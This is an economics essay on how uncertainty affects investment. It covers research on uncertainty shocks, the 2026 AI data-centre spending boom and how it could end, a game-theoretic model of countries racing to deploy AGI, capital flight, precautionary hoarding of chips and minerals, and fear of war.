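Researchers using either method could mistake the effect of bad news for the effect of uncertainty. Tariffs make exporting less profitable even when everyone knows the rates in advance, and investors may buy gold because they expect a recession. Andersson and colleagues chose their episodes and gold-price movements to reduce this problem, but acknowledge that measures of uncertainty can also reflect worsening economic conditions.

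### Cause or consequence of recessions

Recessions could cause uncertainty instead of the other way round. Falling sales may push firms into unfamiliar situations, and governments may respond with new policies whose effects are hard to predict. Ludvigson and colleagues therefore studied economic and financial uncertainty separately, measuring them by how hard it was to forecast 134 mostly economic statistics and 148 financial ones, respectively.

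To separate cause from effect, they generated 1.5 million possible explanations of how production and the two kinds of uncertainty had affected one another, and kept only the 169 that fitted certain historical facts. For example, an explanation had to include a large shock to financial uncertainty during the stock-market crash of October 1987, and a large shock to at least one kind of uncertainty when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008.

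In these estimates, falls in production caused economic uncertainty to rise. A rise in economic uncertainty at first increased production, as the theory of growth options predicts. But a one-standard-deviation rise in financial uncertainty reduced production by about 1% after five years. This finding depends heavily on requiring the estimates to include a large shock in the month Lehman Brothers collapsed. Without that requirement, the data no longer show whether financial uncertainty initially raises or lowers production.

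Ludvigson and colleagues also tested an American index of policy uncertainty of the same type as the one in the ECB article. It too rose mainly in response to downturns, which casts doubt on how much uncertainty contributed to the fall in European investment. But an earlier version of their work found that economic uncertainty substantially amplified downturns that began for other reasons.

Berger, Dew-Becker and Giglio (2017), in *Uncertainty Shocks as Second-Moment News Shocks*, question the causal role of uncertainty in another way. They distinguish realised volatility (large price movements that have already happened) from expected volatility (large movements anticipated in the future). A stock-market crash usually increases both. An approaching election might increase only expected volatility, since prices can stay calm until the result. In the US data, rises in realised volatility were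 followed by economic contractions, but rises in expected volatility had no significant effect.

Investors' behaviour supports the same conclusion. They have historically paid a lot to insure against realised volatility, but not against increases in expected volatility. Berger and colleagues explain both results with a model in which the largest shocks to the economy are usually bad ones. In that case, the bad events cause the damage, and uncertainty about the future only rises at the same time.

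This adds to the doubt about Bloom's 17 shocks, almost all of which also lowered expected growth. Bloom used realised volatility for the years before 1986, when the usual index of expected volatility begins. Ludvigson and colleagues tried to measure how unpredictable the future was, so their finding that financial uncertainty reduces production is also hard to reconcile with Berger and colleagues' result. The option to wait may still affect individual firms, as the evidence on rented equipment suggests, but its effect on the whole economy remains disputed.

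### A slowdown or a collapse

The measured effects are too small to count as an investment collapse. US business investment fell by almost a fifth in the recession of 2008 and 2009. If the ECB estimates scale linearly, a rare four-standard-deviation shock would reduce investment by about 5% to 8%, and a fall of a fifth would require a shock of at least ten standard deviations. The roughly 6% difference in the Census survey is close to the fall in investment at the start of an ordinary US recession.

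Scaling up may underestimate the effect of a very large shock. Banks that have lost money may stop lending, and firms waiting for the same answer may all pause at once. An average for the whole economy can also hide a much larger fall in one industry. If an industry that accounted for a tenth of business investment stopped investing, the total would fall by only 10% if all other firms invested as before.

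If investment falls only because firms are waiting for more information, the fall should also be partly temporary. Once firms have that information, they can still build the projects that turn out to be worthwhile, as they do after the pause in Bloom's model. Firms that cancel a project because they expect it to lose money have no such reason to return to it.

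## Why AI investment has boomed, and what could reverse it

In theory, uncertainty makes firms delay investments they can't undo. Data centres are hard to use for anything else, and few industries are as uncertain as AI. *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty* (Reyes, 2026) cites one estimate that AI will raise US output by 0.9% to 1.6% over the next decade and another that it will raise global output by 7%. Yet Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 as a whole, and several have told investors to expect a further rise in 2027. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

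### What the spending implies about expected returns

Investment can rise despite high uncertainty if expected returns have risen enough. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) calculates how productive AI would have to be to justify the money going into it, using total capital spending by the same four companies and Oracle.

| Year | Capital spending by the five companies ($ billion) | As a share of US private fixed investment |
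|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | 3.3% |
| 2024 | 226 | 4.3% |
| 2025 | 381 | 7.1% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | 13.7% |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 | 19.2% |

The shares are approximate because the companies also build abroad. The 2026 forecast equals about 2.4% of US output, compared with a peak of about 1.5% in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s.

The model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Firms want capital in each sector in proportion to that sector's productivity, so if AI became twice as productive, they would want twice as many data centres. AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, so the $155 billion spent in 2022 was enough to maintain a stock of $620 billion.

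Suppose AI's productivity then jumps by a factor of x. In the first year, firms spend $155 billion on replacing old equipment and $620(x − 1) billion on expansion. In each of the next three years, they spend $155x billion on replacement. Setting the four-year total equal to the companies' 2024 to 2027 spending of $2,452 billion gives an x of about 2.7, so firms are investing as if AI had become about 2.7 times as productive. With a smaller jump, the investment would lose money.

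This measures what managers believe, and Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that those beliefs may be wrong. Telecommunications companies in the late 1990s laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers turned out to need.

In the model, there is also an even chance in both 2028 and 2029 that the following year will bring another productivity jump of the same size. By 2030, AI adds about 5% to output if there are no further jumps, 20% if there is one and 58% if there are two.

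The even chance of another jump raises the capital stock that firms want by 78%, from about $1.67 trillion to $2.97 trillion. The whole increase comes from average productivity, which the possible jump raises by about 85%. If firms knew for certain that productivity would rise by 85%, they would want 85% more capital, so the uncertainty itself slightly reduces investment in this model.

Uncertainty also raises the return that investors demand. With moderate risk aversion, the risk premium rises by about three percentage points in the extreme case where AI makes up almost the whole economy. Under the model's assumptions, AI equipment loses 25% of its value each year and must still return 15%, so each dollar of equipment has to earn 40 cents a year. The higher premium would raise that to 43 cents and reduce the desired stock of equipment by about a tenth, which is small compared with a 2.7-fold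 expansion.

Higher expected returns explain why firms want to build, but not why they build before they know more. The basic version of the model can't explain the timing, because its firms can shrink their capital as easily as they expand it and so lose nothing by building early.

### Lost income and impatient rivals

Companies that delay investing lose revenue when customers already want more than they can supply. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, as saying in late October that demand still exceeded supply. Under the threshold formula for irreversible projects, with a yearly standard deviation of 30%, raising the cost of waiting from 4% to 25% of the project's value a year lowers the threshold for investing from 276% of the project's cost to about 121%.

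Rivals make waiting even less attractive. The project in the earlier example costs 100, is worth 110 today and will be worth either 130 or 90 next year. Investing now yields 10, while waiting is worth 13.6 if the project is still available. If a rival takes it first with probability q, waiting is worth only 13.6 × (1 − q), so investing now is better once q exceeds about 27%.

Greater uncertainty still makes waiting more attractive, even with a rival. If the project could be worth either 150 or 70, waiting is worth 22.7 without a rival, and the firm should invest immediately only if the chance of losing the project by waiting exceeds 56%. Rivalry justifies investing early only when the threat of losing the project is large compared with what the firm could learn by waiting.

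Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, "but that's not the world that we live in". He called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and said Amazon could fund its plan.

The example assumes that a firm secures the project by investing first, but in practice several firms can build for the same customers. Suppose five companies each spend 100 because each expects to win 30% of a market worth 400, for revenue of 120. Their expected shares add up to 150%, so they can't all be right. On average they will receive 80 and lose 20. Wachter and Wachter warn that expectations in the present boom are inconsistent in this way. If so, the 2.7-fold jump is larger than any consistent set of beliefs would justify.

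### Going ahead at an expected loss

Rivalry can even lead players to take a step they expect to leave them worse off. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two countries racing to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays the deployment cost and receives most of the prize if the system is safe. If it isn't, both countries suffer the same catastrophe. Both are indifferent to risk, and the longer they have spent on safety research, the more likely the system is to be safe.

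The country that deploys first can expect

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the other can expect

SπV − (1 − π)D.

V is the value of the prize, S is the loser's share of it, π is the chance that the system is safe, D is the damage a catastrophe does to each country, and I is the cost of deploying. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a country leads or follows, so it cancels when the country compares the two. The country therefore prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I / [(1 − 2S)π].

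Leading yields an expected gain only if V is greater than [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]. When the prize V lies between these two values, a country deploys at an expected loss because it would lose even more if its rival went first. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

Suppose deploying costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, each country would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and the winner takes the whole prize, worth 20. The leader can then expect to lose 14 and the follower 20. Both would prefer that nobody deployed, because then neither would lose anything, but each would rather lead than follow.

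| Cost of catastrophe to each country | Loser's share of the prize | Prize above which a country prefers to lead | Prize above which leading brings an expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 12.5 | 262.5 |
| 100 | 25% | 25 | 50 |
| 100 | 40% | 62.5 | 62.5 |

Making the catastrophe ten times as bad does not slow the race, and it makes the range of losing deployments much wider. Sharing the prize narrows that range, and in this example the range disappears when the loser keeps 40%.

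The result depends on the assumption that a country can't lower the risk by holding back. The follower's payoff is calculated as if the rival will deploy anyway, just as soon and with a system just as likely to fail. Suppose instead that if one country holds back, the other has a 60% chance of deploying. With a prize of 20, a country that holds back then loses 12 on average, compared with 14 if it leads. Holding back is better as long as the rival's chance of deploying is below 70%.

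The size of the catastrophe now matters too. If each country would lose 1,000, restraint is better unless the rival is at least 97% likely to deploy. Even a rival that is certain to deploy may do less harm if it deploys later. If research during the delay raises the chance of a safe system from 80% to 90%, the expected loss from following falls from 20 to 10, and following is again better than leading.

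Other beliefs can instead give a country reason to lead. If it thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, it expects to lose 30 by following, so it should lead however small the prize. Tan points out that AI companies' leaders have used this kind of reasoning to justify their own haste.

In the RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, large shared risks could make cooperation stable. Tan attributes the difference between the two models' results to timing, because countries in the RAND model choose whether to start racing, while those in Tan's model are already racing and each assumes the other will continue. Which model fits better depends on whether governments and companies still believe that their own restraint would influence others.

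In Tan's model, the race comes from the size of the prize and how the players would share it, not from uncertainty about AGI's value. The model includes a measure of how much that value fluctuates, but neither threshold depends on it.

The model is also a poor guide to the financial risks of building data centres. A company that builds too many takes a loss that rivals that held back don't share, so the loss doesn't cancel out between them. Financial risk should therefore still make companies more cautious, unless they expect a crash that would hurt those that waited just as much.

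Competing firms don't always rush to invest. Tan cites a 2002 model by the economist Helen Weeds in which two competitors both hold back if the technology is uncertain enough. This could describe AI if each company thought that its own spending would prompt the others to spend, but spending has already grown rapidly for several years, so companies now have little reason to wait.

### A newspaper index of AI uncertainty

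Reyes tried to measure directly what uncertainty about AI does to the economy. Reyes started with 34,187 articles, dated from 1979 to April 2025, that a news database had labelled as about AI, and kept those from twenty large newspapers and news agencies that contained at least one term from each of three lists, covering AI, the economy and uncertainty. The resulting index is based on the number of these articles each month. It rose sharply when OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in March 2023, when President Biden issued an executive order on AI that October, and when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. It has little correlation with existing measures of economic uncertainty.

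The list of uncertainty terms includes "risk", which makes the index hard to interpret on its own. A journalist who writes that AI puts millions of jobs at risk may be confidently forecasting bad news. Reyes therefore needed a way to separate uncertainty from changes in what people expect AI to do.

The method begins with a statistical model that predicts share prices, wages and other series from their recent history. Movements the model fails to predict are surprises, which can have many causes. To pick out the surprises that come from AI uncertainty, Reyes uses an instrument, a separate series that should move with this uncertainty but not with the other causes. Reyes builds it from news coverage of AI, after separating the part that reflects uncertainty from the part that reflects good or bad news. The estimates are only as reliable as that separation, which is difficult because one event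 often changes both.

After a rise in AI uncertainty, share prices fall sharply and stay lower. Hours worked fall for a time, and wages fall for longer. Employment and industrial production decline only a little and soon recover. Reyes suggests that employers keep trained staff who would be hard to replace, and that workers accept lower pay because they are less sure of finding another job. The changes are larger in industries where AI could take over more tasks.

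Reyes's main findings don't cover business investment, so they don't show whether firms postponed projects. The small effects on employment and production don't suggest a general freeze. Lower share prices could still reduce investment by making it more expensive for firms to raise money. But spending by the five AI companies rose by 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025, so if AI uncertainty held back investment in that period, it must have done so mainly outside those companies.

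### How the boom could end

AI investment could fall steeply even if AI proves as useful as companies now expect. Firms that want 2.7 times as much equipment buy the extra equipment only once, then replace what wears out. In Wachter and Wachter's model, if no further productivity jumps follow, AI investment settles at about $441 billion a year, roughly 60% below their estimate for 2027. By their figures, the drop would equal about 11% of all US private fixed investment. To keep spending at its 2027 level, firms would have to keep raising their expectations for AI.

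The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026) warned that stronger competition could lower expected profit margins and cut investment even if AI delivers the productivity gains. Customers would receive most of the benefit, and the companies that had paid for the data centres would earn too little from them.

Debt makes such a disappointment more dangerous. Until recently, the largest technology companies could pay for their data centres out of profits. Over the year to September 2026, the combined free cash flow (the money left after running costs and investment) of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta fell by 70% to about $62 billion. The biggest data-centre operators now issue 10% of the world's investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1% in 2024, according to Stan (2026) in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*. Smaller companies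 that rent out computing power carry more debt and earn less.

Borrowing also means that uncertain income can do harm even if average income stays the same. Suppose a data centre earns 12 a year on average and its owner owes lenders 9 a year. If its income is either 10 or 14, the owner can always pay. If its income is either 6 or 18, the average is the same, but half the time the owner can't pay without other money. A company with no debt could wait for a better year, but an indebted one may have to sell equipment or cancel its next project. Lenders who expect this will charge more or refuse to lend.

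Many AI companies are also tied together by deals in which a supplier finances its own customer. The IMF examined 14 such deals made since 2023. Investors, led by the large data-centre operators, put about $300 billion of equity into financially weaker AI companies, alongside $650 billion of debt. In return, the investors secured $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. A few of the weaker companies account for most of the funding and promised revenue.

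Suppose a cloud company buys a stake worth 30 in an AI developer. The developer promises to buy 140 worth of computing, so the cloud company borrows 100 to build the data centre. If the developer fails, the cloud company loses its stake and its customer, and it still owes 100. It can look for another tenant, but whatever ruined the developer may have hurt other tenants too. The IMF calls this "wrong-way risk" because the investments lose value just when the revenue that depends on them disappears.

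These arrangements can also hide weak demand for a while, because an order that a customer pays for with its supplier's money looks like any other order in the supplier's accounts. The two companies therefore have private information about how much independent demand there is, which adds to the uncertainty that everyone shares.

The boom is more dangerous because it is concentrated in a few companies. When thousands of firms invest for unrelated reasons, one firm's mistake hardly affects the total. But the five companies in Wachter and Wachter's table sell to many of the same customers and rely on the same forecast of demand for AI. In October 2025 the IMF warned that the stock market depended on a small number of companies even more than it had during the dot-com bubble (The Irish Times, *Stock market ‘concentration risk’ now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns*, 2025).

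Contracts could slow the start of a decline. At the end of September 2026, Google was committed to $924 billion of future purchases. A company with such commitments can't cut its spending as fast as its expectations fall. This protects its suppliers for a time but leaves the company paying for capacity it may no longer want.

The IMF's warnings in October 2026 were mostly about lower returns. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, describe a scenario in which AI investment and profits falter, expectations become less optimistic, and the prices of AI-related assets drop. In a related IMF scenario, disappointment with AI's productivity and profits leads to large cuts in investment, and by 2028 global output is 1.1% lower and US output 1.8% lower, according to the Chinese financial news site 中财网 (*IMF预警AI泡沫破裂风险 全球增长前景蒙上阴影*,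 2026). Part of that loss would come from households spending less because their shares had lost value.

On 19 November the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said enthusiasm for AI had become "way too high". According to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Sees More AI Market Correction as Debt Risks Rise* (2026), she saw no major correction at that point but expected "perhaps a little bit more".

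### Falls in AI share prices

A drop in share prices may mean that investors expect lower profits or that they demand a higher return for bearing risk. In a standard formula, a share is worth next year's payout divided by the difference between the required return and the payout's growth rate. With a required return of 8% and growth of 4%, the share is worth 25 times that payout. A 13% fall in price could come from growth slowing to 3.4% or from the required return rising to 8.6%, and it takes evidence other than the price to tell which.

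On 27 January 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia lost about 17% of its market value, nearly $600 billion, after DeepSeek's new model appeared to match leading American systems with much less computing power. One explanation is that investors expected AI to need fewer chips, which lowered Nvidia's expected profits. Another is that they became less certain how much computing AI would need, which widened the range of possible profits. The rise in Reyes's index at about the same time fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first. Despite the fall in share prices, the five companies went on to increase their capital spending in 2025.

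The evidence is clearer for the largest recent fall. On 29 October 2026, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped by almost 13%, wiping out $500 billion of market value in the company's worst trading day ever. Its cloud revenue had more than doubled, but total revenue and earnings were below forecasts. Search revenue grew by 12%, below the 15% analysts had expected, and investors feared that AI was taking business away from search. Amazon's shares fell by about 7% later that day after it also missed forecasts and reported free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion over the past year.

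Microsoft's shares had risen by about 4% the evening before, when its results beat expectations. The different reactions suggest that investors were mostly revising their profit forecasts for each company, since greater uncertainty about the future of AI alone should have hurt Microsoft too. Weaker search growth had not led Alphabet to cut its planned investment. When it announced its results, it left its 2026 spending plan unchanged and still expected a significant increase in 2027. But its shares fell after that announcement, so the plan doesn't reflect any response to the fall.

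Some market declines that hurt AI companies have little to do with AI. Global share prices fell 8% between February and April 2026 as the war in the Middle East pushed up energy prices and expected inflation, according to The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks*. The IMF warned that a long war could slow AI investment and strain AI borrowers. Rising interest rates can hurt a company that depends on new loans, even if opinions of its technology haven't changed.

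### Investment outside AI

The AI boom could hide weak investment elsewhere. Companies that sell software, advice or entertainment may be postponing projects because they can't tell whether AI will make them obsolete. Wachter and Wachter report that US companies' investment in equipment would have shrunk in the fourth quarter of 2025 without AI spending. Uncertainty about AI could explain this weakness, but so could tariffs and high interest rates.

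In their table, the totals for US private fixed investment in 2025 and 2026 are projections that assume steady growth of about 3% a year, while the AI figures come from the five companies' own plans. Subtracting the companies' spending from the totals leaves about $5.0 trillion in 2025 and $4.7 trillion in 2026. This apparent sharp fall is not stronger evidence, because any unexpectedly large increase in AI spending appears in this calculation as a fall in all other investment.

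If uncertainty about AI raised the risk premium for all firms, it could do more damage outside the AI sector than inside it. In the model, ordinary capital loses only 7% of its value each year and must return 5%, so each dollar must earn 12 cents a year. A three-percentage-point rise in the premium would raise this by a quarter and cut the desired stock by about 28%, compared with a tenth for AI equipment. Long-lived assets such as factories and power stations are more sensitive because the required return makes up more of their yearly cost. But a three-point rise is extreme. In the scenario with one more productivity jump, the premium rises by only about 0.16 points, which would reduce the desired stock of ordinary capital by about 2%.

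AI companies can also reduce investment by other firms by competing for the same resources. When they issue a tenth of all investment-grade bonds, other borrowers may have to pay more. They also buy electrical equipment and hire construction workers that other firms need. A manufacturer that cancels a factory because transformers have become too expensive is responding to current prices, so better forecasts of AI would not change its decision.

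Comparing industries could help separate these causes. Higher borrowing costs affect nearly every firm, whereas uncertainty about AI should matter most to firms whose products AI might replace. Reyes found larger changes in wages and hours in industries more exposed to AI. If investment had also fallen most in those industries, even among firms with similar expected sales and borrowing costs, there would be a much stronger case that uncertainty was responsible.

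## Capital flight and hoarding

Investors who pull money out of a fund and manufacturers who stockpile chips are often reacting to what they expect others to do, whereas a firm can postpone building a factory regardless of other firms' plans. If enough investors or manufacturers react this way, they cause the sell-off or shortage they feared.

Suppose a fund owes 100 investors $1 each. It has $20 in cash and $80 in assets that would fetch only $60 in a hurried sale. If 20 investors leave, the cash covers them and nobody loses. If 50 leave, the fund must sell half its assets to raise the other $30. The remaining 50 investors then share assets worth $40, or 80 cents each. Anyone who expects 50 others to leave should leave too, even if the assets are sound.

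Goods can run short in the same way. Suppose ten firms each need 100 chips a month and their supplier makes 1,000. If all ten get nervous and order 120, the supplier can fill only five-sixths of each order, so each firm still gets 100. But a firm that orders 100 while the other nine order 120 gets only about 85, so it has good reason to exaggerate its needs too.

As in the strike-or-wait game, staying calm is best only if others stay calm. A run can start even if nobody has private information and the assets and the chip supply are as good as before. But something has to make people nervous, and cash or capacity has to be scarce. If the fund held $100 in cash, nobody would have a reason to run.

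### Investors who plan for the worst

Caballero and Krishnamurthy (2008), in *Collective Risk Management in a Flight to Quality Episode*, argue that in the worst rushes into safe assets, investors face ordinary financial risk and also doubt their understanding of the world because of unusual events or untested financial innovations. Investors in their model know what could happen to them but not how it relates to what happens to everyone else. They treat the odds of that relationship as unknown (Knightian uncertainty) and guard against the worst case. In the model, when cash is scarce across the system, greater uncertainty leads investors to reduce their risks and hoard cash.

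In a simplified example, two funds each hold 50 in cash. When a crisis comes, one of them suddenly needs 80, and either is equally likely to be hit first. There is then a 10% chance of a second wave, in which the other fund also needs 80.

If the funds agree to lend to each other, the second lends 30 to the first, which then has no shortfall in the first wave. If the second wave comes, the lender has only 20 left and is 60 short. Each fund's expected shortfall is 3. If neither lends, it is 16.5, because whichever is hit first is always 30 short. If the funds know the odds, they should agree to lend.

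In the worst case, a fund is short by 60 if it lends and by 30 if it doesn't, so a fund that plans for that case keeps its cash. Both funds are now preparing to be hit second, which can't happen to both. *Flight to Quality and Collective Risk Management* (Caballero and Krishnamurthy, 2006) describes investors who together guard against a scenario they know is impossible.

A central bank can help even if it knows less than the funds do. If it promises to lend up to 60 in a second wave, each fund can safely lend in the first. The promise prevents a shortfall of 30 in every crisis, but the central bank has to lend in only one crisis in ten.

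Capital flight is one of the clearest ways uncertainty itself could do economic damage, since investors withdraw even though the average outcome has not worsened. AI could plausibly trigger it because the technology is unfamiliar and much of its financing is new. The model suggests that the damage would be small if investors had plenty of cash and little debt.

### What moves money between countries

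Money can leave a country because foreigners stop investing there or because residents send their savings abroad. *Capital flow waves* (Forbes and Warnock, 2012) calls a sharp fall in foreigners' investment a "stop" and a sharp rise in residents' investment abroad "flight". The net flow can hide either one, because residents may bring money home just as foreigners leave.

Forbes and Warnock found that extreme capital movements were closely associated with global risk, while domestic conditions usually mattered less. Stops in foreign inflows were also associated with trouble in countries linked by trade, banking or geography. An AI scare that began in New York could therefore drain money from an economy whose own prospects had hardly changed. Capital controls had little association with the probability of a stop.

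*Capital Flow Waves—or Ripples?*, which extends the same data, finds that these episodes have not become more common since the global financial crisis, but that they now track global risk less closely and are harder to explain. A rise in fear about AI is therefore a poor basis for predicting whether any countries will lose capital, or which ones.

### AI news and safe assets in 2026

Investors can pull large sums out of a market because its shares have done well. Foreigners withdrew a net $137.36 billion from Asian shares in the first half of 2026, the fastest pace in at least 16 years, according to AsiaOne's *Foreigners dump Asia stocks at record pace as AI winners get crowded* (2026). They were trimming their holdings in South Korea and Taiwan after an AI-driven rally. Suppose a fund wants to keep 10% of its money in one country, and shares there double while its other holdings stay flat.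 That country now makes up 18% of the fund, and the fund has to sell almost half its shares there to get back to 10%, even if its managers are still optimistic about them.

October looked more like capital flight, as foreigners withdrew $49.77 billion from seven Asian stock markets, more than twice the monthly average for the first half of the year. EconoTimes' *Taiwan, South Korea Lead October's $49.77 Billion Asian Equity Outflow* (2026) links the withdrawals to doubts about returns on AI investment and to limits on data-centre construction. South Korea and Taiwan accounted for roughly nine-tenths of the total, according to figures in 이데일리's *AI 수익성 의구심 확산…외국인 韓·대만서 60조 팔았다* (2026).

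But investors leaving AI-related shares were not abandoning South Korea, and much of the money may have stayed in the region. According to Xinhua's *Foreign investors sell S. Korean stocks for 2nd month in October* (2026), foreigners sold a net 25.98 trillion won ($19.5 billion) of South Korean shares and bought a net 7.63 trillion won of the country's bonds. The share sales equalled about 1.4% of what foreigners still held at the end of the month.

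Bad AI news has sometimes sent money into government bonds. On 30 October, global shares fell 1.5% and investors bought US bonds for safety, according to AsiaOne's *Stocks fall on AI cash burn worries while bonds rally with oil* (2026). On 20 November, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 5.3% and the yield on ten-year US government bonds dropped by 0.12 percentage points to 4.93%. Bond prices rise when yields fall, so these bonds gained nearly 1% in price. However, Reuters' *Nasdaq plunges 5% a day after Anthropic debut* (2026) also mentions an investigation into Nvidia's accounts, rising interest rates and the midterm election results, so AI uncertainty was at most one of several causes.

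That weekend, the investment manager Bruce Lee told the business magazine Fortune that there should be a flight to safety, "and I don't see it". Ten-year yields were still near 5% after the S&P 500 share index had fallen more than 11% (Brady, 2026, *The stock market faces a worrying scenario*). America's trading partners had bought 60% less US government debt in the first eight months of 2026 than a year earlier. Lee suggested the trade war as a reason. Inflation and the size of the national debt may also have made bonds less attractive as a refuge. On 25 November, gold fell along with AI shares, but bonds rose (ActionForex, 2026, *AI Selloff Returns Despite Strong US Data*).

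The best example came on 3 December, after the NSA warned about encryption and bitcoin fell. The Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *AI安全恐慌重创风险资产* (2026), reported that government bonds, gold, silver, the dollar, the yen and the Swiss franc all rose. Unlike the October sales, this was a reaction to news about what AI could do, with no new information about AI companies' profits. But ten-year US yields fell by at most 0.05 percentage points, which raises a bond's price by about 0.4%, and S&P 500 futures fell only 0.5%.

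There is little evidence that AI-driven unpredictability has caused capital flight from any country. Investors have moved out of AI shares and sometimes into safer assets, mostly when they had reason to expect lower returns. Daily prices don't measure how much money crossed a border, because a bond's price can rise even if no one trades it.

### When buyers should stock up

A buyer of goods should stock up when

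expected price rise + (chance of running out × loss from running out) > cost of holding the stock.

The holding cost includes storage, interest and any value the goods lose as they age. The table applies the rule to purchases worth $100, with invented but plausible figures.

| Goods | Cost of holding for a year | Expected price rise | Loss from running out | Chance of running out above which the buyer should stock up |
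|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | $35 | $0 | $200 | 17.5% |
| AI chips | $35 | $15 | $200 | 10% |
| Magnets for car motors | $7 | $0 | $2,000 | 0.35% |

AI chips are expensive to hoard because they soon lose value as newer models come out. Magnets keep their value, and a carmaker that runs out of them may have to stop a production line, so even a tiny risk of a shortage justifies a reserve.

A wider spread of outcomes can cause hoarding even if the average stays the same. Suppose a firm needs 100 chips next year and its supplier will deliver either 90 or 110, with equal odds. The average delivery would be enough, but half the time the firm will be 10 short. Each extra chip costs $35 to hold and has an even chance of preventing a $200 loss, so the firm should buy 10 extra. If the supplier will deliver either 80 or 120, it should buy 20. Because being a chip short costs far more than holding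 a spare, stocking up makes sense even if the firm doesn't dislike risk or suspect that anything is being hidden from it.

### Rice, chips and minerals

Governments hoard too, often by banning exports. India restricted exports of ordinary rice in October 2007, other exporters followed, and importers such as the Philippines hurried to buy. The price of Thai rice rose from less than $400 a tonne in January 2008 to about $1,000 in May, although the world's harvest was good. Only about 7% of the world's rice was traded internationally, so importers trying to add 1% of the world's harvest to their stocks could absorb a seventh of that trade. Prices began to fall when Japan seemed likely to release rice from its stores, before it had shipped any, so fear of shortage had clearly caused part of the rise.

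Purchases of AI chips are harder to interpret. Nvidia reported that in the quarter to April 2025 it sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips, which it had designed for China, before a new US licence requirement took effect. It could not ship another $2.5 billion's worth. Chinese companies had good reason to buy early, because the United States had been tightening its export controls since 2022, but DeepSeek's success that January had also given them more use for the chips.

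Memory chips present the same problem. Their contract prices rose by more than half in the first quarter of 2026 alone, after manufacturers moved capacity to the specialized memory that AI processors use. Computer makers then had a reason to order early, but the shortage would have existed even without early orders.

The evidence of precaution is stronger for minerals. In April 2025 China began requiring licences to export seven rare-earth elements and magnets containing them. Its magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and some car factories paused production. In February 2026 the US government announced Project Vault, a reserve of critical minerals with about $12 billion in funding, mostly from a government loan. A reserve holds more than current use requires, though governments also hope such purchases will encourage new mines.

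Orders that rise because firms are building precautionary reserves fall again once the reserves are full, which distinguishes them from orders that rise with ordinary growth. A firm that uses 100 chips a month and builds a three-month reserve over a year buys 1,500 chips that year instead of 1,200, an increase of 25%. The next year it goes back to buying 1,200, whereas it would keep buying 1,500 if its use had grown by 25%. A supplier who mistakes the reserve for growth will build too many factories. Few companies publish how many AI chips they have in stock, so outsiders will mostly have to wait to see whether orders fall.

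The buyers of rice, H20 chips and magnets feared that a government would cut them off. That fear did not depend on uncertainty about what AI would be able to do. Because AI is important, going without chips is more harmful, which encourages hoarding even when everyone agrees on the technology's prospects.

### Fear of war and investment

Fear of war can also reduce investment. Caldara and Iacoviello (2022), in *Measuring Geopolitical Risk*, built an index of geopolitical risk from newspaper coverage of tensions between countries. Investment and employment tend to fall after the index rises, and investment falls more in the industries and firms most exposed to that risk.

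A 2019 draft by Caldara and Iacoviello attributed the harm mostly to threats rather than actual wars and attacks. The published version attributes it to both. Either way, a crisis over AI could reduce investment even if it ended peacefully.

However, the index doesn't isolate uncertainty. The published study also associates higher geopolitical risk with a higher probability of economic disaster. Suppose a project costs 100 and is worth 110 in peacetime but nothing after a war. With a 2% chance of war, its average value is 107.8, so a firm should build it. With a 10% chance, the average falls to 99, so the firm should not. The project's value is also more uncertain in the second case, but the lower average is enough to stop the project.

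### Why losing trade could lead to war

Economic fear may in turn make war more likely. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that states become more willing to fight when they expect to lose trade they depend on. *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016) contains three reviews of the book and Copeland's reply.

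In Copeland's example, a state's economy produces 100 without trade and 110 with it. If a partner later cuts off trade, output falls to 85, because the state has reorganised its economy around imports and markets it no longer has. Its dependence is 25, the gap between 110 and 85.

Suppose this state expects a war to be worth 95 after losses. If it thinks trade has an 80% chance of continuing, it expects 105 from peace and has no reason to fight. Below a 40% chance, war looks better. Copeland assumes that leaders are neutral towards risk, so the state values an even chance of keeping its trade, which is worth 97.5 on average, the same as a certain 97.5. In this theory, a wider spread of possible trade outcomes therefore doesn't cause war unless the state also expects less from peace on average.

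Copeland's main case is Japan in 1941. The United States had cut off Japan's oil, and three rounds of diplomacy failed to restore the supply. Patrick Shea, one of the reviewers, objects that a state can adapt to losing a trading partner and return to its earlier level, say 100. Copeland answers that its rivals may have grown to 115 or 130 by then, and that Japanese leaders feared this relative decline.

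Shea also asks why Japan waited until after the embargo to go to war if it was worried about future trade. Copeland replies that states try diplomacy first. In Copeland's account, President Roosevelt kept the embargo because Japan would have used American oil to attack the Soviet Union. Restoring trade might therefore have led to a different war.

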